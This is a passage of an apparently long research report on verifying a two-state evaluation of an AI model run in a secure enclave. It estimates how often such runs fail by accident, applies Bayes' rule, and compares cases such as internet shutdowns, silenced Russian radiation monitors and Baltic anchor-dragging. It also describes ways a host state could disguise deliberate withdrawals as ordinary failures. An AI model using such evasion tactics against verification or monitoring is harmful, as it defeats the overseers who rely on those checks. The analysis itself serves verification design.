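The second machine could also use a different maker's chips. Schnabl and colleagues point out that their audits can run independently on several types of enclave, so each party can later decide which attestation to trust. This would help a state that doesn't trust the other state's chip maker. But each enclave holds both secrets, so breaking into either enclave is enough to steal them.

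That risk makes the choice of the second host difficult. Gu and colleagues note that the H100's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. O'Gara and colleagues note that the physical security of today's enclaves is not designed for operators whom nobody trusts or inspects. State B already accepts the risk of a physical attack when it sends its questions to a machine in State A. If State B hosted the second enclave, State A would have to accept the same risk for its model's weights. A host in a third country would keep the weights out of State B's buildings, but both states would have to trust that host not to attack the machine.

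## How likely is an innocent explanation?

When the enclave stopped responding in hour 17, its records were consistent with both a deliberate power cut and a failed transformer. To judge which is more likely, State B needs to know how often such machines stop by accident and how often a state in State A's position would stop one on purpose. Engineers have published many figures on accidental stops, but there are none on deliberate ones because no two states have publicly run such an evaluation.

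### Failure rates in large clusters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the best-known figures, which come from Meta's training of its language model Llama 3. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in about 21.2 million GPU-hours (54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs), or about 2 per 100,000 GPU-hours. The evaluation between the two states takes 192 GPU-hours (eight GPUs for 24 hours). At Meta's rate, it would fail by itself about 0.4% of the time, or once in 260 runs.

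The table converts other published figures in the same way. Two come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes later training at Meta. For one of the jobs, the paper gives the number of servers instead of GPUs, so the conversion assumes eight GPUs per server. The figure for B200s, a newer Nvidia GPU, comes from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), and the figure for the K2 model comes from *LLM360 K2* (2025). *TrainMover* (2024) and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cite the two older figures at the bottom.

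| Cluster or job | Reported failures | Rate for 8 GPUs in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 419 in 54 days | 0.38% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.23% |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 0.64% |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 17 in 55 days | 0.49% |
| K2, 480 GPUs | Hardware trouble almost every week | About 0.2% |
| Meta, jobs with 1,024 GPUs | One every 7.9 hours | 2.4% |
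| Meta, OPT model, 992 A100s | Over 40 in two weeks | 2.3% |

The newer rates lie on both sides of 0.4%, so the Llama 3 figure is still a reasonable estimate for a well-run cluster. The two older rates are about six times as high.

*Story of Two GPUs* compares two generations of GPU in the Delta system. On average, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error every 88,768 hours, and an older A100 every 283,271 hours. At those rates, a 24-hour computation on eight GPUs has about a 0.22% chance of such an error with H100s and 0.07% with A100s. The H100s have 2.4 times as much memory, so more bits can flip. But other parts of the GPU have improved. Errors in its control processor, which made every affected A100 job fail, were about 300 times rarer per machine on the H100s.

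Counting every serious error gives a much higher figure. A Delta machine with four H100s had one every 292 hours, so eight H100s would have about a 15% chance of at least one in 24 hours. However, 1,737 of the 1,821 errors were failed memory accesses, which bugs in users' programs can cause. Software quality could therefore matter far more than the choice of GPU.

### From a training cluster to one enclave

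In some ways, a single enclave should be more reliable than a share of a training cluster, because one machine has far fewer connections that can fail. In Meta's job with 32,000 GPUs, about 14% of the interruptions came from faulty switches and cables or from timeouts while GPUs waited for each other.

But training teams watch thousands of machines and remove the bad ones, while the two states may have only one machine and no record of how it behaves. Errors are a particular risk if that machine is new. Delta had errors about ten times as often during its test period as in normal operation, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) warns that a new cluster is more likely to contain faulty GPUs.

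The software is probably an even greater risk. Engineers fix a training program's bugs over the weeks it runs, but an evaluation may use its particular combination of model, questions and scoring code only once. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found errors in 6.7% of evaluation tasks on one cluster, although none involved a failed GPU or a failed link between GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure trouble meant that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a programming benchmark, a loss of 4.6%. These were short tasks and single problems rather than 24-hour runs, but they make an innocent failure rate of 5% believable for an untested setup.

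Better preparation can reduce this rate. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, after its developers adjusted the time, memory and processor capacity for each task.

None of these rates come from enclaves, and comparable figures for enclaves don't seem to exist. An enclave adds steps that ordinary jobs don't need, such as attestation and key release. If three such steps each failed in 1% of runs, they would add about 3 percentage points to the failure rate, far more than the 0.4% from ordinary interruptions.

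Operators also stop machines on purpose for harmless reasons. Llama 3's training had 47 planned interruptions in addition to the 419 unexpected ones. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 manual interruptions in three months, mainly to change code or test new settings. The states could forbid such stops during a 24-hour run. Maintenance would then be a poor excuse but still a possible one, since host maintenance caused 42 of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's job with 32,000 GPUs.

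### Errors that don't stop the run

Some hardware faults change a result without stopping the computation. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as incorrect results from a processor with no sign of trouble from the hardware. It can happen because some of a chip's circuits have no error protection.

According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. At Meta's rate, silent corruption would affect about one in 18,000 runs of the two states' evaluation. In Salpekar and colleagues' data, corruption and other numerical errors caused 5.5% of interruptions, a rate that would affect about one run in 8,000.

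Both figures leave out unnoticed errors. Engineers can sometimes spot corruption during training because the corruption can disturb the model's progress, but a single evaluation score gives them no such warning. In one case during training, 32 neighbouring numbers among 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

The errors also come from a few faulty machines. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, or roughly one in 600. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a similar figure of about one in 1,000 machines for Meta's whole fleet. If State A's machine is one of these, repeating the evaluation on it may produce another wrong score. Meta finds such machines by running the same training calculation on many servers, with all random variation switched off, and looking for results that differ. The states could test their machine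 this way before the evaluation.

### Weighing a single failure

Suppose the run has stopped and State B wants to know the probability that State A withdrew. Let w be the probability of a withdrawal before the run began, and q the probability of an innocent failure, meaning a crash, a partition or a hardware fault. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

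P(withdrawal | failure) = w / (w + (1 − w)q).

This assumes that a withdrawal always makes the run fail. For example, in 100,000 runs with w = 1% and q = 0.4%, State A withdraws from 1,000, and 396 of the other 99,000 fail innocently. About 72% of the 1,396 failures are therefore deliberate. If q is 5% instead, 4,950 runs fail innocently, and only about 17% of all failures are deliberate.

The answer would be 81% with Meta's newer rate of 0.23% and 67% with Lablup's 0.49%. These changes are small compared with the effect of the prior w that State B starts with.

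| Prior probability of withdrawal | Innocent failures in 0.4% of runs | In 2.4% | In 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| 1% | 72% | 30% | 17% |
| 10% | 97% | 82% | 69% |

State A will say that it never intended to withdraw and that even 0.1% is too high. State B may think 10% is too low for a rival with an embarrassing model. They could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the probability of a deliberate stop, which is 20% if they start from 0.1% and 97% if they start from 10%.

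The two states have a better chance of agreeing on how much a failure should change their minds. Bayes' rule can also be written with odds, where a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. A failure multiplies the odds of withdrawal by 1/q, which is 250 if q is 0.4% and 20 if q is 5%. This factor is the same for both states, whatever their priors.

They can also measure q with test runs on harmless material. If a machine completes n runs without failing, State B can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Sixty clean runs would be enough to rule out a rate of 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.4% would take about 750 clean runs, or two years on one machine. State A, as the host, could also make some test runs fail so that the machine seems unreliable in advance.

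Events after the failure provide more evidence. Delta's H100 machines were down for an average of 2.2 hours after a failure, although one memory error took 19 hours to clear. An hour of silence is therefore normal, but a week without a restart needs explaining. State B should be more forgiving if State A can't name a cause. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports ByteDance's counts of 38,236 explicit failures, which left clear signs such as error messages, and 5,948 implicit ones, whose causes are often hard to find. So even the operator may have had trouble finding the cause of about 13% of failures.

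Identifying the machine at fault can be hard even with full access to every machine. Meta's diagnostic tool, which had such access, identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures. In the rest, it narrowed the search to a few servers, usually because it was unclear whether the sender or the receiver of a message was at fault.

### Several failures in ten runs

One failure may be bad luck, but repeated failures should be rare. If failures are independent, the probability of exactly k failures in n runs is

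C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Adding up the terms from k = 3 to k = 10 gives the probability of at least three innocent failures in ten runs. It is about 1 in 130,000 if q is 0.4%, about 1 in 700 if q is 2.4%, and slightly more than 1% if q is 5%.

These are the chances that an honest state would have so many failures, which is different from the chance that a state with so many failures is honest. To calculate the second, State B also needs to assume how a dishonest state would behave. Suppose State B initially thinks there is a 1% chance that State A is a saboteur whose runs fail 30% of the time. Such a saboteur would have a 62% chance of at least three failures in ten runs. After seeing that many failures, State B should put the probability of sabotage at 99.9% if q is 0.4%, but only at about 35% if q is 5%.

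The 99.9% figure is too high because real failures are not independent. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of clusters at Meta, describes "lemon nodes", machines that fail repeatedly because of a defect, age or a wrong setting. Finding and removing them reduced the failure rate of jobs with at least 512 GPUs from 14% to 4%. At Lablup, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job, although some of these exclusions were precautions.

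Failed restarts cluster in the same way. Lablup's system made 73 automatic attempts to restart failed jobs, in 12 series, and only four of the series ended in success. Once a job had failed, the next attempt usually failed too, because the original cause was still there.

Suppose one machine in a hundred is faulty and fails in 30% of runs, while the others fail in 0.4%. If the states use one randomly chosen machine for all ten runs, the probability of at least three innocent failures rises from 1 in 130,000 to about 1 in 160. A faulty machine causes failures as often as the saboteur does, and State B initially gave each a 1% chance, so after three failures the probability of sabotage is about 50% instead of 99.9%.

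Moving the later runs to another machine helps, since a defect in the first machine stays behind. But some causes affect many machines at once. In Meta's job with 32,000 GPUs, a bug in the storage drives' built-in software stopped a growing number of them from saving data. If all the machines share such a bug or a faulty power supply, switching machines won't end the failures.

### Hiding withdrawals among ordinary failures

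A state that knows the usual failure rate can withdraw rarely enough that its withdrawals pass as innocent failures. Suppose the states carry out 100 runs and 5% normally fail. State A withdraws from the three runs whose results it fears most, and five others fail innocently. An honest state would have eight or more failures about 13% of the time, so State B has little reason to complain. If only 0.4% of runs normally failed, the three withdrawals alone would stand out, because an honest state would have three or more failures less than 1% of the time.

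State A therefore benefits from an unreliable machine. It could choose an old one, cool it badly or leave known bugs in the software. State B would then have to treat frequent failures as normal.

But the three withdrawals help State A only if they remove bad results, and that pattern can expose them. Suppose State A withdraws only when the score is going to be bad, and one score in five is bad. If a repeat of the failed run produces a bad score, State B should multiply the odds of withdrawal by five, because only a fifth of innocent failures would occur on runs with bad scores. With a prior of 1% and innocent failures in 5% of runs, the probability of withdrawal rises from 17% to about 50%. If innocent failures occur in 0.4% of runs, it rises from 72% to 93%.

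State B can also compare failures across different kinds of test. Suppose ten runs test the model on weapons and ten on harmless subjects, in random order on the same machine. Four runs fail, all of them on weapons. If failures had nothing to do with the subject, the probability of this would be

C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845,

or about 1 in 23. If six runs failed, all on weapons, it would be about 1 in 185. The states don't need to agree on a normal failure rate for this comparison. A lemon can't easily explain the pattern either, because it would fail on both subjects.

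The difference in crash rates could still have an innocent cause. Questions about weapons might produce longer answers that use more memory, so those runs would crash more often even if nobody interfered. State B would need to match the two kinds of test in length and memory use before treating the difference as strong evidence of interference. To target the weapons runs, State A would also have to be able to tell which test is running.

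## How have deliberate cut-offs been told from accidents in practice?

Nobody has yet had to explain a failed evaluation between two states. But outsiders have often had to explain why a country's internet connection, a monitoring station or an undersea cable stopped working, and in some cases they found the cause.

### Internet shutdowns and ordinary outages

Governments sometimes order network operators to disconnect a whole country, and from abroad such a shutdown looks just like an accidental partition. In *Destination Unreachable* (2023), Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues compared 219 national shutdowns in 35 countries with 714 spontaneous outages in 150 countries, all between January 2018 and August 2021.

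Most of the events came from IODA, a project that watches for outages in three ways:

- It checks which blocks of internet addresses other networks can still find a route to.
- It sends test messages to about 4.2 million blocks at least every ten minutes and counts the blocks that answer.
- It monitors a range of unused addresses and counts how many senders in each country stray traffic comes from.

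Bischof and colleagues recorded an outage if at least two of these signals dropped together, or if one dropped and an outside source confirmed the outage. They also checked whether the signals had dropped in unrelated countries, because a drop everywhere would suggest a fault in IODA's own equipment.

Because none of the signals shows who caused a disruption, Bischof and colleagues relied mainly on Access Now, a digital rights organisation that lists a shutdown only when it is confident that somebody intended it. Its evidence comes from local partners, news media, companies, governments and anonymous insiders. The researchers added events that news reports had linked to a government order or to school exams, and treated everything else as spontaneous.

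The two groups differed in several ways.

| Feature | Shutdowns | Spontaneous outages |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 5.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Duration is a multiple of 30 minutes | Over 55% | 15% |
| Start is on the hour or half hour (universal time) | 87.4% | 39.6% |
| Median interval between starts in the same country | 1 day | 39 days |
| Interval is exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 days | 67.7% | 0.17% |
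| All three IODA signals drop | 94.5% | 55.3% |

Most of these differences arise because officials schedule shutdowns for set times. In local time, 74.2% of shutdowns began exactly on the hour, while spontaneous outages were about equally likely to begin at any minute. Syria repeatedly cut its connection at 2 or 4 in the morning because of exams, and Myanmar did so every night at midnight for a time in 2021.

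Some timing features are much better evidence of a shutdown than others. About 20% of the events with precise timing were shutdowns. Given that base rate, a new disruption that starts on the hour or half hour has only about a 36% chance of being a shutdown. This is partly because IODA records some signals in ten-minute steps, so about a third of random starts would also seem to fall on the hour or half hour. If the disruption starts exactly one, two, three or four days after a similar one, the chance is about 99%.

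Political events also help distinguish shutdowns from accidental outages. Shutdowns occurred on 1.6% of election days and 0.1% of other days, while spontaneous outages occurred on 0.3% and 0.2%. A national disruption was therefore roughly five times as likely to be a shutdown as an outage on an election day, but about half as likely on other days. The shutdown rate on days with a coup was 28.6%, but this reflects only two shutdowns in seven coups.

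The form of government was less useful for telling the two apart. Authoritarian countries had more shutdowns, but they also had more spontaneous outages, perhaps because they invest less in infrastructure.

If a government hid its order well, its shutdown would be mislabelled as spontaneous. Bischof and colleagues checked for this by testing whether outages labelled spontaneous also clustered around elections, coups and protests. These outages did not cluster that way, which suggests that few political shutdowns were hidden among them.

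A more serious limit is that Myanmar, Syria and Iraq account for almost four fifths of the shutdowns with precise timing, so the patterns partly reflect the habits of three governments and might not hold for others. Bischof and colleagues also acknowledge that their results could help censors avoid detection. A state that wanted its shutdown to look accidental could start it at 17:23 instead of 17:00.

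Bischof's *First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages* proposes using the features as a checklist for investigators, but warns that the checklist may not be perfect. It also announces plans to add a "Shutdown Indicator" to IODA.

### When every network fails at once

Later work on Iran looked at how evenly a disruption affects different operators. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) counted the Iranian machines visible to an internet-wide scanning service. Between 7 and 16 January 2026, the number fell by 98.7% on the state telecom network, 95.5% on commercial networks and 94.4% on mobile networks. Separate companies with separate equipment are unlikely to suffer such similar losses by coincidence, so the losses probably had a common cause.

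A government order is one such cause, but a power cut is another. *Down for Failure* (2019) describes a system that uses the same pattern to detect power cuts. It reports one when all the internet providers in a region are similarly affected, because other faults usually affect only some of them. According to the paper, a damaged submarine cable or a nationwide internet blackout could also affect every provider, but news of such large events should quickly reveal the true cause.

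When connectivity drops evenly across providers, that helps rule out a fault at one company, but other evidence is needed to tell an ordered shutdown from a power cut. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) attributes the January shutdown to state control over the country's digital infrastructure.

The next cut-off, on 28 February, came during American and Israeli military operations. Connectivity fell to about 4% of its usual level and then to about 1%. According to the same paper, this was consistent with the disconnection Iran carried out during the June 2025 conflict. Such cases are harder to judge in wartime, because a government has a reason to disconnect the country and accidental damage is also more likely.

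### Russian monitoring stations in August 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at the Nyonoksa missile test site in northern Russia released radioactive particles. Over the following days, several Russian stations that test the air for such particles stopped sending data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The stations belong to a worldwide network run by the CTBTO, which shares the data with all states that have signed the treaty.

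Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that only two of Russia's seven stations were still transmitting by 13 August. That would make five silent stations, while many reports mentioned four.

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Outsiders could not inspect the equipment, but they could calculate where the wind had carried the particles. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* lists when the simulated cloud reached each station.

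| Station | Simulated arrival of the particles | Data transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August, 12:00 | Stopped on 10 August |
| Kirov | 11 August, 12:00 | Stopped on 10 August |
| Zalesovo | 13 August, 18:00 | Stopped on 13 August |
| Bilibino | Possibly 15 to 18 August | Stopped on 13 August and resumed by 19 August |

The Moscow Times (2019) reports that the two stations nearest the explosion went offline just before the particles were likely to arrive. According to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019), two other stations, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, were away from the cloud's path and kept working throughout. Ordinary network faults would not depend on the cloud's path.

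Russia also had a plausible motive. It had been testing a new weapon, and the mix of radioactive substances in the air can reveal what kind of device exploded. The Defence Ministry ran both the test and the monitoring stations, so it had the means to cut the stations off as well as the motive.

Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, reports that the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fall silent independently within days of each other. This is evidence against five separate breakdowns, but Russia had blamed communications, and a single fault in a shared network could cut off several stations at once. The order of the failures and the two stations that kept working are better evidence against that explanation, because a shared fault would also have had to leave the right stations working.

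The match with the wind was not perfect. Bilibino went silent at least two days before the simulation suggested that any particles might arrive.

When Bilibino and another station, Peleduy, came back, they began sending the data they had failed to send earlier. Their instruments had evidently kept recording, and only the transmission had stopped. This rules out a broken sensor at those two stations, but the connection could have been either blocked or faulty. State B would face the same ambiguity if the enclave resumed its heartbeats with an hour of extra work done.

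Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov later also argued that sending the data was "strictly voluntary", which defended Russia's right to stop transmitting but left open whether it had done so. Zerbo had written publicly of technical problems at the two nearest stations. Several outside analysts thought a deliberate cut-off was likely, but they based this on timing and motive, and no inspection confirmed it.

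### The damaged cameras at Karaj

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had four cameras in a workshop at Karaj, Iran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 23 June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack damaged the site. Iran blamed Israel and removed the cameras. Inspectors eventually saw the broken equipment.

The inspectors could not examine the four cameras until 4 September, 73 days after the attack. According to an IAEA report quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2021), one was destroyed, another was severely damaged and the other two were apparently intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and data storage were not among the remains.

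The attack was a good explanation for why the cameras had stopped, and satellite images of the damaged roof supported it. The dispute was about the missing recording, which Iran's atomic energy organisation said the sabotage had destroyed. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, doubted this and called the disappearance "very strange", according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

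By then it was hard to tell from the remains whether a missing part had burned in the attack or somebody had removed it during the next ten weeks, when only Iran controlled the equipment. If the inspectors had arrived on the first day, they could have searched the debris where it fell.

Iran also told the IAEA in October that it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that Grossi rejected the idea and offered to let Iran inspect the cameras with IAEA officials present. Each side thus had a reason not to trust the other alone with the equipment.

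Meanwhile, the inspectors could not install replacement cameras. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that Iran let them service the equipment at every other necessary location between 20 and 22 September but turned them away from the Karaj workshop on 26 September. Iran agreed to new cameras in December. According to a Reuters report republished by Sawt Beirut International, the footage was still missing early in 2022.

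The Karaj case also adds sabotage by a third country to the list of withdrawal, crash, partition and hardware fault. If a third country sabotaged the machine running the evaluation, the stop would be deliberate, but State A would be innocent.

### Missed blocks in Ethereum

Validators, the participants who put down a deposit to help run the Ethereum blockchain, can profit by staying silent. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, grouped into epochs of 32, and picks a validator for each slot to propose the next block of transactions. If no block appears, the others see only an empty slot. The validator's computer may have crashed, its connection may have failed, or it may have chosen not to publish.

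A validator can gain by leaving its slot empty because of RANDAO, the procedure that produces the random numbers for choosing future proposers. Each block adds a value to the RANDAO mix. The validator can't choose this value, but it can withhold it by not publishing the block. Validators with slots near the end of an epoch benefit most, since few others can change the mix after them.

An operator that controls the last two slots of an epoch can work out how many slots each choice would give it in a later epoch.

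| Choice | Blocks now | Slots later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish both | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Publish only the first | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Publish only the second | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Publish neither | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If all blocks are worth the same, the operator gains two blocks by skipping the first slot. A 12-second computer crash would have left the same public record. State A is in the same position when it can read the score before deciding whether to release it.

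A single missed block reveals little, so investigators have to look at many. An honest validator's crashes should be unrelated to how much it gains from them, but a manipulator should miss unusually many slots near the end of an epoch, when missing them can benefit it. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) mainly calculates a manipulator's best possible strategy, but it also discusses what traces manipulation would leave.

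Even honest validators miss some slots more often than others. The paper finds frequent misses in slots 0, 1 and 2, at the start of the epoch, and suggests that validators have had less time to react to their assignments. Slots 24 and 25 also have slightly more misses than usual, which the paper links to the point when votes pass a two-thirds majority. An investigator who expected all slots to have the same failure rate could mistake these patterns for manipulation. Comparing one operator with others in the same slots avoids this problem.

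The motive can be hard to measure too. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) notes that earlier analyses mainly counted how many blocks a manipulator could propose. But some blocks are worth far more than others, because the proposer can make extra profit, known as MEV, by choosing and ordering their transactions. The paper therefore calculates strategies for several kinds of reward, including transaction fees and arbitrage. A validator might give up two ordinary blocks for one very valuable block, and an investigator who only counted blocks would see no motive.

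Ethereum has 7,200 slots a day, so a careless manipulator would soon produce enough evidence for a statistical test. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* leaves open whether a careful manipulator could profit while remaining undetectable.

### Three ships and their anchors

Between November 2024 and December 2025, three cargo ships damaged cables by dragging their anchors across the Baltic seabed. In each case, the cable and the ship's track alone could not show whether the crew had lowered the anchor on purpose. Investigators reached a different conclusion about each ship.

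The *Vezhen* damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia in January 2025. Swedish authorities seized the ship on suspicion of sabotage, questioned the crew, and examined the ship's data recorder and video footage of the anchor falling. They released the ship on 3 February. In October, the Swedish Security Service announced in *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025) that the damage was accidental, and blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

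gCaptain gives the sequence of events. Three separate devices should have held the anchor, but two had been out of order for some time. A large wave broke the third during a storm, and the anchor fell with its full length of chain. This slowed and turned the ship, but the autopilot corrected the course without setting off an alarm. The ship reached the cable the next day.

The ship's owner had said from early on that the anchor fell in high winds. Without the broken lock, the recorder and the video, this claim would have been as hard to check as State A's claim that a GPU had burned out. Inspectors with physical access can therefore clear an innocent party as well as identify a guilty one.

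Swedish investigators had much less evidence in the case of the Chinese ship *Yi Peng 3*, which damaged cables in November 2024. China let them aboard, but they worked under time pressure. The Record's *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break* reports that the investigators did not get the ship's data recorder or surveillance images, and that Chinese officials sat in on the few interviews with the crew.

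The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority was left with two explanations. The crew might have released the anchor deliberately, although doing so on a moving ship would have endangered them and the ship. Or the anchor might have come loose because nobody had secured it properly. The authority thought two facts counted somewhat against an accident: the anchor machinery was undamaged, and the ship had dragged the anchor for a day and a half without anyone noticing.

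The second fact looks weaker because the crew of the *Vezhen* also failed to notice a dragging anchor until the following day. The authority could not rule out either explanation. News outlets reported this finding differently. The Record's headline stressed that Sweden could not rule out sabotage, while Jones (2025), in *Sweden says no proof Chinese ship meant to damage cables*, stressed the lack of evidence for it.

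The third ship, the *Fitburg*, dragged its anchor chain and part of the anchor for about 130 kilometres across the Gulf of Finland on 31 December 2025. It crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline and damaged two of the cables. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the Helsinki District Court found that the anchor's lock worked and that the anchor had been up when the ship left St Petersburg the day before. Both findings count against an accident.

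The court concluded that the offences were intentional and that the anchor had gone down in Russian waters, according to Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*. In November 2026, it sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. Teige (2026), in *Finland Jails Fitburg Crew*, says the judgment can be appealed.

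The state of the lock helped to separate the two cases that reached a conclusion. The *Vezhen*'s was broken, and the *Fitburg*'s was not.

### What the two states would lack

| Case | Most useful evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National internet disruptions | Patterns across hundreds of events, with reports from people on the ground | Clear differences between the groups, but uncertainty about single events |
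| Russian monitoring stations | Timing compared with the wind, and two stations that kept working | Deliberate cut-off suspected but not confirmed |
| Karaj cameras | Inspection of the remains after 73 days | Missing recording still unexplained in early 2022 |
| Missed Ethereum blocks | Comparison of misses across slots | Open |
| *Vezhen* | Broken lock, data recorder and video | Accident |
| *Yi Peng 3* | A restricted visit to the ship | Undetermined |
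| *Fitburg* | Working lock, and the anchor's position at departure | Deliberate, in a judgment open to appeal |

The two states would have few events to compare. Bischof and colleagues could see that shutdowns tended to start on the hour because they had 182 precisely timed ones. After a single failed evaluation, a stop at exactly 17:00 would be only weak evidence that it was deliberate, and State B would not know State A's habits. Even ten runs would be far fewer than Ethereum completes in a few minutes.

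Independent measurements would help State B test claims of large outages. If State A blamed a regional power cut, State B could check whether other networks near the machine had also gone offline, as *Down for Failure* does. If they had all kept working, State A's explanation would look doubtful. But such data would hardly show a burned-out GPU or the failure of a transformer that served one building. The Russian stations were easier to judge because outsiders could calculate where the particles would go and compare seven stations. The evaluation has only one machine, and outsiders can make no similar calculation about a failure inside it.

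State B might know of a motive for State A to stop the run, such as an embarrassing score, but a motive is most useful as evidence when it is stronger at some times or places than at others. Elections happen only on some days, and the radioactive cloud reached only some stations, so investigators could check whether the silences occurred when and where there was a motive. If State A dislikes the whole evaluation, its motive is equally strong in every hour, so a stop in hour 17 fits the motive no better than a stop in hour 3.

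Physical access helped most in settling the cable cases, and it is what State A would be least willing to grant. The machine is on State A's territory and contains the weights of State A's model, so State A could restrict a visit, as China did on the *Yi Peng 3*, or delay it, as Iran did at Karaj. Sweden held the *Vezhen* while it investigated, but State B cannot seize a data centre in State A.

Even with full access, inspectors might learn less from a computer than from a ship. A burned circuit board would support State A's claim of a hardware fault, much as the broken lock supported the *Vezhen*'s owner. But an undamaged machine would be weaker evidence of a withdrawal than the *Fitburg*'s working lock was of a deliberate act, because a software crash or brief power failure can stop an innocent state's computer without damaging the hardware.

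## How could a two-state evaluation be arranged so that failures can be explained?

Swedish investigators could explain why the *Vezhen*'s anchor fell because the ship already carried a data recorder and video equipment. The two states could likewise agree before a run on what to record, who will keep the records and what will happen if the run stops. Researchers who design verification for AI agreements have written little about this. They concentrate on catching violations and mention outages and broken equipment mostly in passing.

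### What current proposals offer

Cankaya addresses this question most directly in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI. In the proposed system, devices in one state's data centre copy the network traffic and send hashes of it to the rival state. The rival later picks some of the hashes at random. Computers that each side trusts then repeat the matching calculations inside the data centre and compare their results.

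A mismatch could come from a hidden violation, a flipped bit or a mistake in the checking software. An inspected state that can always blame a malfunction has less reason to obey the rules, but if its rival treats every malfunction as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants the states to learn from tests which false alarms are typical, and to agree on a series of steps that disclose more each time and always end in a finding of technical error or malice.

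Explaining every failure is probably impossible, since an ordered power cut and a failed transformer can leave the same records. An honest procedure must therefore sometimes end with "unknown". Cankaya does not cover what an investigation should involve, because that is partly a political question, and asks readers to suggest a procedure.

Under one strict rule in the paper, a state fails the check outright if it can't produce the data behind a recorded hash. A careful state would therefore keep a second copy of that data.

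Faults can also leak secrets. A rival's checking computer that sees secret data could be set to disagree with the others only if a certain bit is 1. The rival would then learn that bit from whether a result comes out. Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before becoming suspicious. A commenter on the online version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, objects that a cheater could hide among the false alarms until the inspectors learn to ignore them. The commenter adds that the rate of false alarms limits what any investigation can establish.

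In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues discuss broken equipment in more practical detail. They consider sealed shipping containers full of AI chips, which a state could move while its rival monitored them remotely. A container that lost contact for "X seconds", a threshold they leave open, would automatically have to come in for reinspection. They also advise states to expect a certain rate of malfunctions and install spare capacity, and to have an inspector watch whenever staff replace a chip.

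For the most sensitive checks, Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both states monitor. State A would then no longer control the power switch. But they expect that each state might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory on its own. Such a wipe would be a permitted stop, but it would also destroy evidence.

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a state with ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, demand more intrusive checks, have the machines switched off temporarily, or impose part of a penalty. They also note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. State B would then only have to prove that State A had refused an agreed step, such as a restart, not that it was hiding a bad score.

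Baker and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation to handle hardware errors that change results. They consider such errors very rare, citing one study that found up to one memory error per billion hours and another that found up to thirty. The H100s in the Delta system had about 11,000 uncorrectable memory errors per billion hours. These figures cover different devices and kinds of error, but the two states should plan for the higher one.

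Other proposals deal with the stages before and after a failure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers how to detect a violation but does not specify the response. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows its dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would first consult each other and could then request a challenge inspection or bring in an executive council.

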